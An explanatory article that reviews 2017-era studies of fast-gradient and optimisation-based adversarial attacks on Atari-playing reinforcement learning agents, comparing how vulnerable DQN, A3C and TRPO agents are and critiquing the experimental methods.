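# How fast-gradient attacks affect Atari agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO

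## The agents, the games and the one-step attack

A fast-gradient attack makes a neural network err by changing its input very slightly. The attacker works out how the network's output responds to each number in the input, then raises or lowers every number by the same tiny amount, whichever does more harm. The method comes from image recognition, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to make classifiers mislabel pictures that looked unchanged to a person. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to programs that had learned to play Atari video games, and the programs' scores fell sharply.

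A reinforcement learning agent begins with no knowledge of the game, tries actions, and adjusts its network to collect more reward. Several algorithms can make that adjustment, and agents trained with different ones often reach similar scores, but they may differ in how easy they are to attack. Since 2017, experimenters have compared the vulnerability of agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. They usually test the agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the Atari 2600 console and gives researchers access to its screen and score.

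### The screen and the network

The console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours. To reduce the computation needed to process these frames, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted each one to grey, shrank it, and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels covering the playing area. The network's input is a stack of the last four squares, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. In the attack experiments these numbers usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

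The agent receives a stack of frames because a single frame doesn't show motion, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The agent typically picks an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice, so a bad choice lasts for four frames. A stack therefore covers 16 frames of play, or about a quarter of a second.

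The details of the set-up vary between laboratories. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses "sticky" actions, where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) shrank their frames to 42 by 42 pixels, a quarter of the usual number.

The network is small, with roughly 680,000 weights for a game with six actions. Its first layer slides 16 filters, each a grid of 8 by 8 weights, across the image in steps of four pixels. A second layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 in steps of two. A layer of 256 units then combines their outputs, and the output layer gives one number for each action the game allows, which ranges from 4 to 18 actions in the games that Mnih and colleagues used. A rectifier follows each hidden layer, replacing negative values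 with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

Huang and colleagues used this same network for all three algorithms they compared. The algorithms' inventors had not all used it. TRPO was first tested on Atari with a network of only 33,500 weights, so comparing the original designs would have mixed the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the network.

### Four ways to train an agent

All of these agents learn to increase their return, the total game score collected in one episode, from the start of a game to its end. During training, the algorithms use a discounted version, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, for some γ slightly below 1. The algorithms differ in what the network outputs. A value-based agent estimates how good each action is and takes the best one, while a policy-gradient agent directly learns a probability for each action.

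DQN, short for deep Q-network, is value-based. For a situation s and an action a, its network outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Such estimates ought to be consistent with one another: the value of an action should equal the reward r that it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. DQN adjusts its weights to shrink the squared violation of that rule,

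(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and uses an earlier copy of the weights. The data come from a replay memory of the last million frames, from which the algorithm draws 32 transitions at random for each update. To keep exploring, the agent takes random actions during training, all the time at first and later one time in ten. Mnih and colleagues also clipped every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so the Q-values are not in units of game points. At test time the choice is greedy: the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, however narrow its lead.

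A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of a game in parallel instead of using a replay memory (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each copy updates one shared set of weights without waiting for the others. The network has two outputs that share all the layers beneath them: the policy π(a|s), which gives a probability for each action, and V(s), the return that the agent can expect from s. Every few steps, the algorithm estimates the advantage of the action taken by adding the rewards just collected to the value V of the situation reached, then subtracting the value predicted at the start. The update raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A small bonus for entropy, the spread of the probabilities, keeps the policy from settling too early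 on a single action. A2C is the same method with the copies running in step. At test time, an A3C or A2C agent normally samples its action from the learned probabilities, although an experimenter can make it always take the most probable one.

Policy-gradient methods have a known weakness, which is that one oversized update can wreck a policy that was playing well. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with it by limiting the size of each update. Their algorithm, TRPO, plays a large batch of steps with the current policy π and then looks for a new policy π′ that makes the average of

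[π′(a|s) / π(a|s)] · A(s, a)

as large as possible, where A is the advantage. It does so under one constraint: the KL divergence between π and π′, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, must stay below a bound when averaged over the situations visited. Huang and colleagues set the bound at 0.01 and ran 2,000 such updates of 100,000 steps each. The policy that comes out is stochastic, like A3C's, and the agent samples from it.

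PPO (proximal policy optimization) aims at the same restraint with simpler means. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a clip on the ratio ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s), maximising the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A).

When an action turns out better than expected, raising its probability improves PPO's objective only until the probability is 20 per cent above its old value. For an action that turns out worse, lowering the probability stops helping at 20 per cent below. Ordinary gradient steps can then reuse each batch several times without changing the policy too much. PPO's inventors call this 20 per cent clip range ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of an attack. PPO agents also sample their actions. In the same work, Schulman and colleagues reported that A2C performed as well as A3C or better, which is one reason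 later attack studies often train A2C instead.

Neither TRPO nor PPO is designed to resist small input perturbations, although the term "trust region" may suggest otherwise. TRPO's constraint compares the policy before and after a weight update at the same input, π(·|s) against π′(·|s). An attack keeps the weights fixed and adds a perturbation η to the input, and no term in the training objective limits the resulting difference between π(·|s) and π(·|s + η). A policy trained through thousands of small updates can still react sharply to a change of 0.001 in its pixels. If agents trained with TRPO or PPO prove more robust, the cause must be something other than the algorithms' limits on policy updates.

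### The fast-gradient step

The attack is easiest to see on a linear function, g(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Let the attacker add a perturbation η in which no entry is larger than a budget ε. The output then changes by w·η, the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ. Each term is largest when ηᵢ equals +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. So the best perturbation is

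η = ε · sign(w),

and it shifts the output by ε times the sum of |w|.

The attack gets its power from that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that if the weights have average magnitude m and the input has n numbers, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the size of the input even though no single number moves by more than ε. For an Atari stack n is 28,224, so a budget of 0.001 moves the output by about 28m. Random noise of the same size moves the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel independently goes up or down by ε with equal probability, the expected shift is zero, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.17m. The calculated step therefore moves the output √n, or 168, times as far as typical noise does. With unequal weights the advantage is smaller.

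A neural network is not linear, but around any given input its gradient supplies a linear approximation. Putting the gradient of a loss J in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for its output, and ∇ₓ J for the list of derivatives of J with respect to each input number. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, computes all 28,224 derivatives. Pixels with a derivative of exactly zero do not change.

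The accuracy of the linear approximation is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly; rectifiers, for example, are linear on either side of zero. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against this explanation, because the networks tested were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The attack still works, but the factor of 168 holds for a linear function and can't be used to predict the exact effect on a trained agent.

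In image recognition J measures the distance between the network's answer and the true label. A frame of Pong has no true label. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that a well-trained agent is usually right and treated its own preferred action as the correct answer. J is then the cross-entropy between the agent's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on the preferred action â, which reduces to

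J = −log π(â|x).

Raising J lowers the probability of â, the action the agent would otherwise favour, but does not steer the agent towards the action that would lose the most points. Kos and Song used the same loss against A3C.

Against DQN the recipe fails as it stands. A greedy agent in effect gives probability 1 to its top action and 0 to the rest. A minute change in one pixel leaves the top action on top, so these probabilities do not move, J stays at zero, and its gradient is zero for almost every input. The sign of zero is zero, and the perturbation vanishes. The exceptions are inputs where two actions tie. Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

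p(a) = exp(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(x, b)/T), with the temperature T set to 1 and the sum taken over all actions b.

These probabilities change smoothly with the input, and the loss −log p(â) has a usable gradient. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the agent still plays greedily.

Working out the gradient shows what the step does. At temperature 1,

∇ₓ J = Σ p(a) · [∇ₓ Q(x, a) − ∇ₓ Q(x, â)],

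so the attack raises the rival actions relative to the preferred one and gives most weight to the rivals that already stand high. If it closes the action gap, the difference between the best and the second-best value, the greedy choice flips. For a policy-gradient agent the formula is the same, with the network's raw action scores in the place of the Q-values. In that respect the two kinds of agent face the same attack. One difference remains. A policy-gradient agent's softmax is part of the agent, whereas the temperature for DQN is the attacker's choice. With two actions it makes no difference, because it rescales the gradient without altering any sign. With more it determines how much each rival counts, and a temperature of 1 need not suit the scale of the Q-values in every game. A weak result against DQN could therefore mean a sturdy agent or a badly tuned attack.

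FGSM in its usual form changes every input value by the same amount, ε. Huang and colleagues also tried two other versions. One scales the perturbation in proportion to the gradient and holds its overall Euclidean length to ε√n, where n is the number of input values. The other caps the total change at εn and concentrates it on the most influential pixels, pushing each to black or white. At ε = 0.001 that total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 input values from one extreme to the other, and a person could spot the resulting dots. The usual version at the same ε is invisible. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot even record it, because neighbouring shades are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. An attacker making so small a change has to alter the values on their way into the network, because rounding would erase a change to the picture on the screen.

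All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target network's weights. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, computing the gradient on a separately trained network and applying the resulting perturbation to the target. In either case, taking many small gradient steps within the same perturbation budget (PGD) makes the attack stronger, but each step requires another pass through the network. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) thought that one-step attacks might be the only feasible kind for tasks as demanding as reinforcement learning.

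The one-step attack is fast enough to run during play. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed it in 1.3 milliseconds for a DQN agent playing Pong, where about 16 milliseconds pass between frames. But they noted that the gradient covers the whole stack of four frames, three of which the agent has already stored, so the attacker needs to change the agent's memory as well as the incoming frame. In the experiments, the attacker can do both.

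### Scoring an attack

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but changing a game-playing agent's action may not lower its score. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three distinct effects: move up, move down and stay put. An attack that swaps one "up" action for the other doesn't affect the game. Experimenters therefore let the agent play whole episodes with a new perturbation at each decision and compare returns.

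An evaluation needs the clean return, the return under attack, and the return under random noise of equal size for each agent and budget. The noise return helps distinguish an agent that is vulnerable to a calculated direction from one that fails whenever its input is slightly noisy. The main results table in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) lists the clean reward for DQN and A2C, then the reward under random noise, then the reward under each attack. The size of the noise needs checking, because Kos and Song drew theirs uniformly between 0 and a maximum β, so it only brightened the frame and changed each pixel by half of β on average, while FGSM moves pixels up or down by the full ε.

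Pong has the clearest scale. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Schulman and colleagues listed returns of −20.4 for random play, −3.0 for a human expert and 20.9 for TRPO. An agent whose return drops from 21 to −21 under attack loses every point and does no better than random play.

Percentages can mislead on such a scale. A fall from 21 to 0 is a loss of 100 per cent of the clean score but only half of the possible range. Percentages can also mislead in games with no negative scores, because random play still earns points. The same list gives 179 for Space Invaders and 110 for Seaquest. An agent reduced to those scores has lost all its skill, but the lower its clean score was, the smaller its percentage loss will look. Huang and colleagues averaged each reported return over only ten episodes, as did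 Tekgul and Marchal, so chance also affects the results.

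## The 2017 comparison of DQN, A3C and TRPO on four games

On 8 February 2017, Huang and four co-authors, including Goodfellow, published the first comparison of training algorithms under a fast-gradient attack. They said nobody had yet used adversarial examples against a trained reinforcement learning agent. The one earlier attack study they cited involved an adversary who interferes during training.

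Huang and colleagues had some reason to doubt that the results from image recognition would carry over to agents. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of pictures have seen the same data, but an agent collects its own data by playing. Its algorithm and random starting weights influence which screens it sees, so two agents that play equally well may have learned to rely on different features. The experiment tested two possible consequences: that some algorithms yield more robust agents than others, and that a perturbation computed on one agent has no effect on another.

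### Sixty training runs

Huang and colleagues tested DQN, A3C and TRPO on Pong, Chopper Command, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They wanted a variety of games, and noted that Chopper Command and Space Invaders involve multiple enemies. In Chopper Command the player flies a helicopter and protects a convoy of trucks from enemy aircraft. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to bring divers to the surface before the air runs out. In Space Invaders the player shoots rows of descending aliens from the bottom of the screen. The comparison does not include PPO because it was published only later that year.

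The 2017 comparison used five agents for each of the twelve combinations of game and algorithm, each trained from different random starting weights, for a total of sixty. The attacks targeted only agents whose score over the last ten training iterations came within 80 per cent of the maximum, with at most three agents per combination. The experiment therefore covers at most 36 agents, and some combinations, including A3C on Seaquest, produced only one that qualified.

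Choosing the best agents is reasonable, because an agent that never learned the game has no score for an attack to reduce. But it hides some of the variation between training runs. Four of the five A3C runs on Seaquest missed the 80 per cent mark, so the same algorithm with the same settings produced agents of very unequal skill. It is unknown whether they also differed in robustness, because those four were never attacked.

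Each remaining agent played ten episodes under attack at each of several limits on perturbation size. All the agents used the same network architecture and repeated each action for four frames.

Mnih and colleagues noticed in 2013 that the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent that sees only every fourth frame, so they switched to every third frame for that game alone. Sygnowski and Michalewski explained in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) that a shot appears only every second frame, so an agent that sees only the frames in between never sees it. Huang and colleagues showed agents every fourth frame in all games and do not mention merging neighbouring frames, which would have made the shots visible. Their Space Invaders agents may therefore have been unable to see the shots they had to dodge. If all three algorithms received identical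 frames, this weakened them alike and does not change their ranking.

### The effect of a budget of 0.001

The attack lowered the scores of agents trained with all three algorithms in all four games. In many cases the usual version of FGSM, with ε = 0.001, cut the return by half or more. This is the only figure for the drop that Huang and colleagues give in the text. They show the other results as curves of average return against ε, without a table of values, so readers have to estimate the figures for a particular game from the plots.

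Losing half the score means different things in different games. The returns that Mnih and colleagues measured in 2013 for DQN agents with the same network give a sense of the scale, although the 2017 agents were trained separately and may have scored differently. Mnih and colleagues did not test Chopper Command.

| Game | DQN, no attack | Random play | Return after a 50% fall | Share of the lead over random play that is gone |
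|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | −20.4 | 10 | 25% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 110 | 853 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 179 | 291 | 72% |

A score loss of "half or more" is mild damage in Pong, where an agent that falls from 20 to 10 still wins comfortably, but near-collapse in Space Invaders, where the same percentage loss wipes out most of what the agent learned. Even before any attack, DQN agents of this kind were weak at Seaquest and Space Invaders next to the human expert in the same 2013 comparison, who scored 28,010 and 3,690 respectively.

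The size of the perturbation is easier to pin down. On the 0-to-255 scale of an 8-bit image, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. A pixel that starts at 120 and moves to 120.255 goes back to 120 when the image is saved. To survive rounding, a change has to exceed half a grey level, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.002. (The sum assumes that each pixel sits on a whole grey level before the attack, as it does if the shrunken frame is itself stored in 8 bits.)

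Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its input. In their best-known demonstration, on a network that labels photographs, they used a step of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on that network's number scale. They used 0.25 for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white and tolerate much larger changes. The Atari agents failed at a step of 0.001, 250 times smaller than the one used for digits.

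Rounding every pixel to a whole grey level before the network reads it would cancel the attack at ε = 0.001. Huang and colleagues did not test the agents with this step, and it would be a poor defence, because an attacker can move each pixel by one full level, which people still can't see. But the figure of 0.001 does not estimate what an attacker could do by altering the picture on a screen.

In one of the published examples, a change this small makes a DQN agent lose a point in Pong. The ball is heading for the agent's side, and on the clean input a good move has the highest Q-value. After the perturbation, a different action has the highest Q-value, and the agent misses the ball.

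### DQN's larger losses

Huang and colleagues found that agents trained with DQN were more susceptible than the others, especially to the usual version of FGSM on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They wrote that A3C and TRPO agents "seem to be more resistant", but did not rank the two against each other. They also did not explain why DQN agents were more susceptible, though later researchers proposed several explanations.

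Chopper Command is not listed among the games where the difference stood out, so the ranking comes mainly from the other three. One of these is Seaquest, where the A3C results come from a single agent.

The few-pixel version of the attack, which turns selected pixels black or white, did the most damage of the three versions at equal ε. In the published Pong example, it draws a false ball below the real one, and the DQN agent goes after the false ball. Huang and colleagues noted that DQN was especially susceptible to the usual version of the attack, but they made no such remark about the few-pixel version. DQN's greater fragility may therefore be partly due to how its network responds to thousands of tiny changes at once, and it might not hold to the same degree when the attacker adds a visible object to the image.

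Two features of the attack could affect the ranking in opposite directions. The first is the softmax temperature, which the attacker needs for DQN and which Huang and colleagues set to 1. A poor choice could only have weakened the attack on DQN. DQN still lost more, so the true gap would then be larger than the measured one.

The other feature is that FGSM takes a single step. Huang and colleagues chose it because it needs little computation, and accepted that it would succeed somewhat less often than more intensive methods. If A3C and TRPO networks are more nonlinear around a typical frame, one straight step will overshoot or miss the worst direction, making the networks seem more robust than they are. An iterated attack (PGD) would find more of the weak spots. The experiment can show that DQN agents lose more performance under FGSM, but not whether A3C and TRPO agents would withstand a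 stronger attack.

Huang and colleagues also reported no control with random noise. This hardly matters at ε = 0.001, but at the larger perturbation budgets they plotted, some of the performance loss could come from sensitivity to noise in general.

### Attacks computed on another agent

The attacker had the target's weights in the runs described so far. Huang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks with two kinds of adversary that lack them. The first knows the game, the network's layout, the training algorithm and its settings, but not the random starting weights, and computes the perturbations on another agent of the same kind. The second also doesn't know the training algorithm, so it computes the perturbations on an agent trained with a different one.

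The 2017 comparison covered every pairing of attacker and target among the top-performing agents. When an algorithm had three such agents for a game, each could attack the other two, giving six pairings within that algorithm. If every algorithm had three agents for the game, each target algorithm would have eighteen more pairings, because each of its three agents could be attacked by the six agents trained with the other two algorithms. A3C had only one qualifying agent on Seaquest, so under the stated rules there was no second A3C agent to attack it.

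Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target. Perturbations from the target's own network lowered the return most, followed by those from another agent trained with the same algorithm, then those from an agent trained with a different algorithm. Even this last kind lowered the return significantly in most games, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. The study was partly motivated by doubt that independently trained agents would be similar enough to share a weakness, and that doubt proved mostly unfounded.

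The difference nearly disappeared with the few-pixel version. For most combinations of game and algorithm, a perturbation computed on an agent trained with another algorithm did almost as much harm as one computed on the target itself. The false ball in Pong suggests an explanation, which Huang and colleagues did not test. Any agent that has learned to follow the ball is likely to follow a convincing copy of it, whereas small changes spread over the whole frame don't resemble an object and depend more on the exact weights of the network used to compute them.

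The second adversary is supposed to know nothing about how the target was trained, but its stand-in agent always had the same layers, filters and preprocessing as the target, because every agent in the experiment did. It had also trained on the same game in the same emulator. These results therefore don't show how well the perturbations carry over to a network with a different architecture.

The transfer runs could have helped with the ranking, because an attack computed on an A3C agent does not involve the softmax temperature that the attacker has to choose for DQN. Applying the same A3C perturbations to a DQN agent and a TRPO agent would compare the two targets under an identical attack. This comparison could be biased in DQN's favour, because A3C and TRPO agents may resemble each other and so share more weaknesses. Huang and colleagues ran the necessary pairings, but they grouped all attacks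 from other algorithms together in their plots and did not comment on which targets were most robust.

### Unequal training and separate code

A fair test of the three algorithms would change only the algorithm. Huang and colleagues used the same network for all three, but matched the training much less closely.

A3C and TRPO each trained for 200 million steps, which for A3C meant 200 iterations of 1,000,000 steps. For DQN, the paper gives the training time, two days, and the length of an epoch, 100,000 steps, but not the total number of steps. The TRPO and A3C runs took about as long as DQN's, between one and a half and two days, but they used servers with many processor cores, while DQN used a server with a graphics processor.

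Older measurements give a rough estimate of how much DQN could train in that time. Mnih and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for 50,000 weight updates, which works out to 4.8 million updates in two days. Sygnowski and Michalewski, who used the same DQN code as Huang's group, also reported roughly 48 hours for one training run modelled on that earlier work. If the agent takes one step per update, DQN had played about a fortieth as much as A3C or TRPO when training stopped. A machine ten times as fast would have reached 48 million steps, still less than a quarter of the others' total.

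Counting steps may overstate the difference between DQN's training and A3C's. DQN draws 32 stored transitions for each update, so 4.8 million updates process about 154 million examples, not far from the 200 million steps that A3C used once each. DQN's examples were less varied because they came from a much smaller set of screens, reused many times. The smaller set and the repetition could each affect how a network reacts to a slightly altered frame, but the direction isn't obvious. Attacking the agents at several points during training would have shown whether they become more or less robust as it continues, but Huang and colleagues report no such test.

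The code also differed. TRPO ran on a parallel version of rllab, a research framework that Duan and Abbeel, two of the five authors, had helped write. The DQN and A3C programs came from two outside repositories. The A3C program, *async-rl*, was an independent attempt by a programmer known as muupan to reproduce the published algorithm. After 80 million training steps on Breakout, muupan reported results slightly worse than the original ones. The project's notes also list an unresolved bug in the training script, but it is unclear from them whether the bug was already there when Huang's group used the code. muupan's timings agree with the group's. Training for 80 million steps took about 17 hours on the same type of server, so 200 million would take a little under two days.

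The comparison tested each algorithm with only one program and one set of parameters, so its results don't separate the effects of the algorithm from those of its implementation. A bug or a weak setting could affect the results, though it would not necessarily make an agent easier to attack. The parameters included the weight of A3C's entropy bonus, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.01, following the algorithm's inventors. This weight affects how often the agent takes its preferred action, with or without an attack, but they did not vary it, and DQN has no counterpart to the bonus.

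DQN also chose its actions greedily, while A3C and TRPO sampled theirs from stochastic policies. If an attack makes an agent rank a worse action above the best one, a greedy agent takes the worse action every time, while one that samples may still pick the best action nearly half the time. A comparison can fairly include this difference because it is part of how people normally use the algorithms. But the result doesn't show whether DQN's training produced a more fragile network or its greedy play made the damage more visible. Having A3C and TRPO play greedily too would have separated these explanations.

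### How many agents stand behind the ranking

Huang and colleagues reported no significance tests, and with so few agents, a test within one game would have had little power. If a game had three DQN agents and three A3C agents, and the algorithm made no difference, every DQN agent would still lose more than every A3C agent one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three agents out of six. In Seaquest, which had one A3C agent and at most three DQN agents, every DQN agent would lose more than the A3C agent by chance at least one time in four.

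Running ten episodes per result doesn't make up for this, because it reduces the effect of luck within a game but still tests only one agent. A greedy DQN agent in an emulator without randomness also plays the same game every time. Mnih and colleagues avoided this in 2013 by making their DQN agents take a random action one time in 20 during testing. Huang and colleagues describe their DQN agents as fully deterministic at test time and mention no random starts or other source of variation. Unless the emulator added randomness, the ten DQN episodes at a given budget were identical.

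The results also depend partly on chance in when training ends. Sygnowski and Michalewski saw large swings in score from one epoch to the next with the same DQN code. When they retested their best Breakout networks with new random seeds, the scores were about 30 per cent lower. An agent saved one epoch earlier or later could have had a noticeably different clean return, and perhaps responded differently to the attack. The rule for choosing agents also treated the algorithms unequally, because ten iterations cover 10 million steps of A3C training but only 1 million steps of TRPO.

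Agreement between games is the best evidence that the ranking was more than luck. If the games are independent trials, and every DQN agent lost more under attack than every agent it was compared with on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the odds of a coincidence would be one in 20 × 20 × 4, or 1,600. Huang and colleagues did not publish the result for each agent, so this calculation shows only what the data could have supported. It also accounts only for chance, and not for a flaw in the DQN program, the two-day limit or the greedy play, which were the same in every game. Such a flaw would have produced the same ranking three times. Ruling that out requires testing agents that other researchers trained with their own code.

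## Two other 2017 studies of A3C and DQN agents

Kos and Song worked independently of Huang and colleagues and published in May 2017. They attacked only A3C agents playing Pong, so their results can't rank the algorithms, but they ran the noise control that Huang and colleagues' February comparison lacked and tested how often an attacker has to intervene. Lin, Hong and colleagues attacked both DQN and A3C agents in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in March 2017. They agreed with Huang's group that DQN was usually the more vulnerable of the two, but not on Pong.

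### Noise and calculated perturbations on Pong

Kos and Song trained an A3C agent until it reached the best possible score for several episodes, then perturbed every frame it saw. Random noise between 0 and β made little difference up to β = 0.02, or about five grey levels on an 8-bit screen. From β = 0.05, about thirteen levels, it severely damaged the agent's play. FGSM, which they tested at budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded with much smaller perturbations.

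In their introduction they call FGSM "an order of magnitude" more effective than noise, but in their results they write "orders of magnitude". Their settings support the smaller claim. If 0.001 is enough for FGSM and 0.02 is too little for noise, noise has to be more than 20 times as large to do similar harm. Noise changes each pixel by only half of β on average, so the ratio of average changes is more than ten. The true ratios could be higher, because FGSM might also work below 0.001, but they report no smaller budget.

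The A3C agent failed under attack even though its small input should have made the attack harder. Kos and Song describe the input as a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers. On a linear function, a calculated step with an input of that size has 42 times the effect of random noise, compared with 168 times for a full-sized stack of frames.

For A3C on Pong, the damage at ε = 0.001 therefore comes from the perturbation's direction, not its size. None of the three groups reported the same control for DQN.

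### Attacking fewer frames

An attacker who alters every frame does more work and is easier to detect. Kos and Song tried three ways of doing less, all with ε = 0.001. In one, they perturbed only every tenth frame, which had little effect. In another, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

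A perturbation therefore stays useful for at least ten frames. Most of a Pong screen looks the same from one frame to the next, so the gradient probably keeps its sign at most pixels, although Kos and Song did not measure this. Reusing a perturbation for ten frames also cuts the attacker's computation to a tenth.

Xiao, Pan, Song and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker who can query a network but not see its weights can estimate the gradient by nudging each input number up and down in turn. That takes two queries per number, or 56,448 for the usual Atari frame stack. Xiao and colleagues classed this attack as too slow to run in real time on every frame, but feasible if the attacker reuses one perturbation on later frames.

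Kos and Song's third method perturbed a frame only if the agent's own value estimate, V(s), was above 1.4 on the clean frame. They reasoned that a high value means the agent is close to winning a point, so a mistake at that moment should do more harm. This method altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

The comparison keeps the number of perturbed frames almost equal but doesn't control how they are spaced. High values probably come in runs, in which case the value rule perturbs many frames in a row. The blind rule leaves nine clean frames after each perturbed one, which gives the agent enough time to correct a bad move. Perturbing runs of frames at random moments would have shown how much of the benefit came from good timing and how much from perturbing consecutive frames. Kos and Song did not report such a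 test.

### Retraining and a map of the agent's choices

Kos and Song also kept training the agent while perturbing each frame with either noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε = 0.001 or 0.005). Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough noise or FGSM during retraining, the agent withstood certain levels of attack, including perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Kos and Song thought FGSM might work better than noise, but they called the results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

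They then mapped the agent's choices around a single Pong frame. They moved away from that frame in two directions in input space, the FGSM direction and a random one perpendicular to it, and coloured each point by the action the agent took there. The map was fragmented, with small steps often leading to a different action, even after they merged Pong's six actions into the three that differ in effect. Retraining did not smooth the boundaries between actions and seemed to fragment the regions further. If the map is accurate, retraining protected the agent's score without making its choice of action more stable around that frame.

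Some of the fragments may come from the way Kos and Song drew the map. An A3C agent picks its actions at random from the learned probabilities, so they sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common. If the agent gives one action a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, the less likely action will still be the most common in 39 per cent of these sets of seven. Neighbouring points would often get different colours even if the network's output barely changed between them. Plotting the action with the highest probability would have avoided the problem.

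### An optimisation attack on five games

Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They used an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner instead of FGSM because it had broken several defences that limit simpler attacks.

FGSM takes one step of a size the attacker chooses, whereas the optimisation method searches over many steps for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen outcome. Lin and colleagues wanted the agent to prefer the action it had originally ranked last. They measured a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel and stopped the search once this fell below 0.007. That is almost two grey levels, so it can survive rounding to 8 bits, unlike a change of 0.001. Xiao and colleagues classed this kind of attack as too slow to run during play.

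Lin and colleagues also wanted to attack as few steps as possible. Their timing rule measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

where the maximum and minimum run over all actions. The attacker perturbs the input only when c reaches a chosen threshold. For DQN, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1. In their Pong example, the agent has no strong preference while the ball is far away, and an attack at that moment has no effect on the score. Later, when the agent strongly prefers to move up, the attack makes it move down instead and it misses the ball.

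The same threshold means different things for the two algorithms. If a DQN agent values one of its six actions 0.1 higher than the other five, which are equal, c is only 0.017. For an A3C agent that gives nearly all the probability to one action, c can be close to 1. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting the return against the share of steps attacked instead of against the threshold.

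On average, attacking about 25 per cent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. The share depends on the game and the agent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the same timing rule to their own A3C agents in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and attacking 9.0 per cent of steps was enough on Pong and 4.5 per cent on Breakout. They also found that an agent can strongly prefer one action even when the moment is not critical. In a driving simulator, the rule tended to select such moments, when the car was going straight.

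A second tactic, the "enchanting attack", lures the agent into a situation the attacker chooses. A separate network predicts future frames, and a planning algorithm tries 2,000 sequences of actions to find one that leads to the target situation. The attacker then perturbs the input so that the agent takes the first action of the plan, and plans again from the new situation. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games for targets up to 40 steps ahead. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Success is not measured by the score, so the tactic could have provided a second comparison of DQN and A3C. Lin and colleagues plotted the success rates for both but did not say which was easier to lure.

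"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" compared the two algorithms under the timed attack and found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most games, but not in Pong. It tentatively explained this by suggesting that higher-scoring agents may be more robust.

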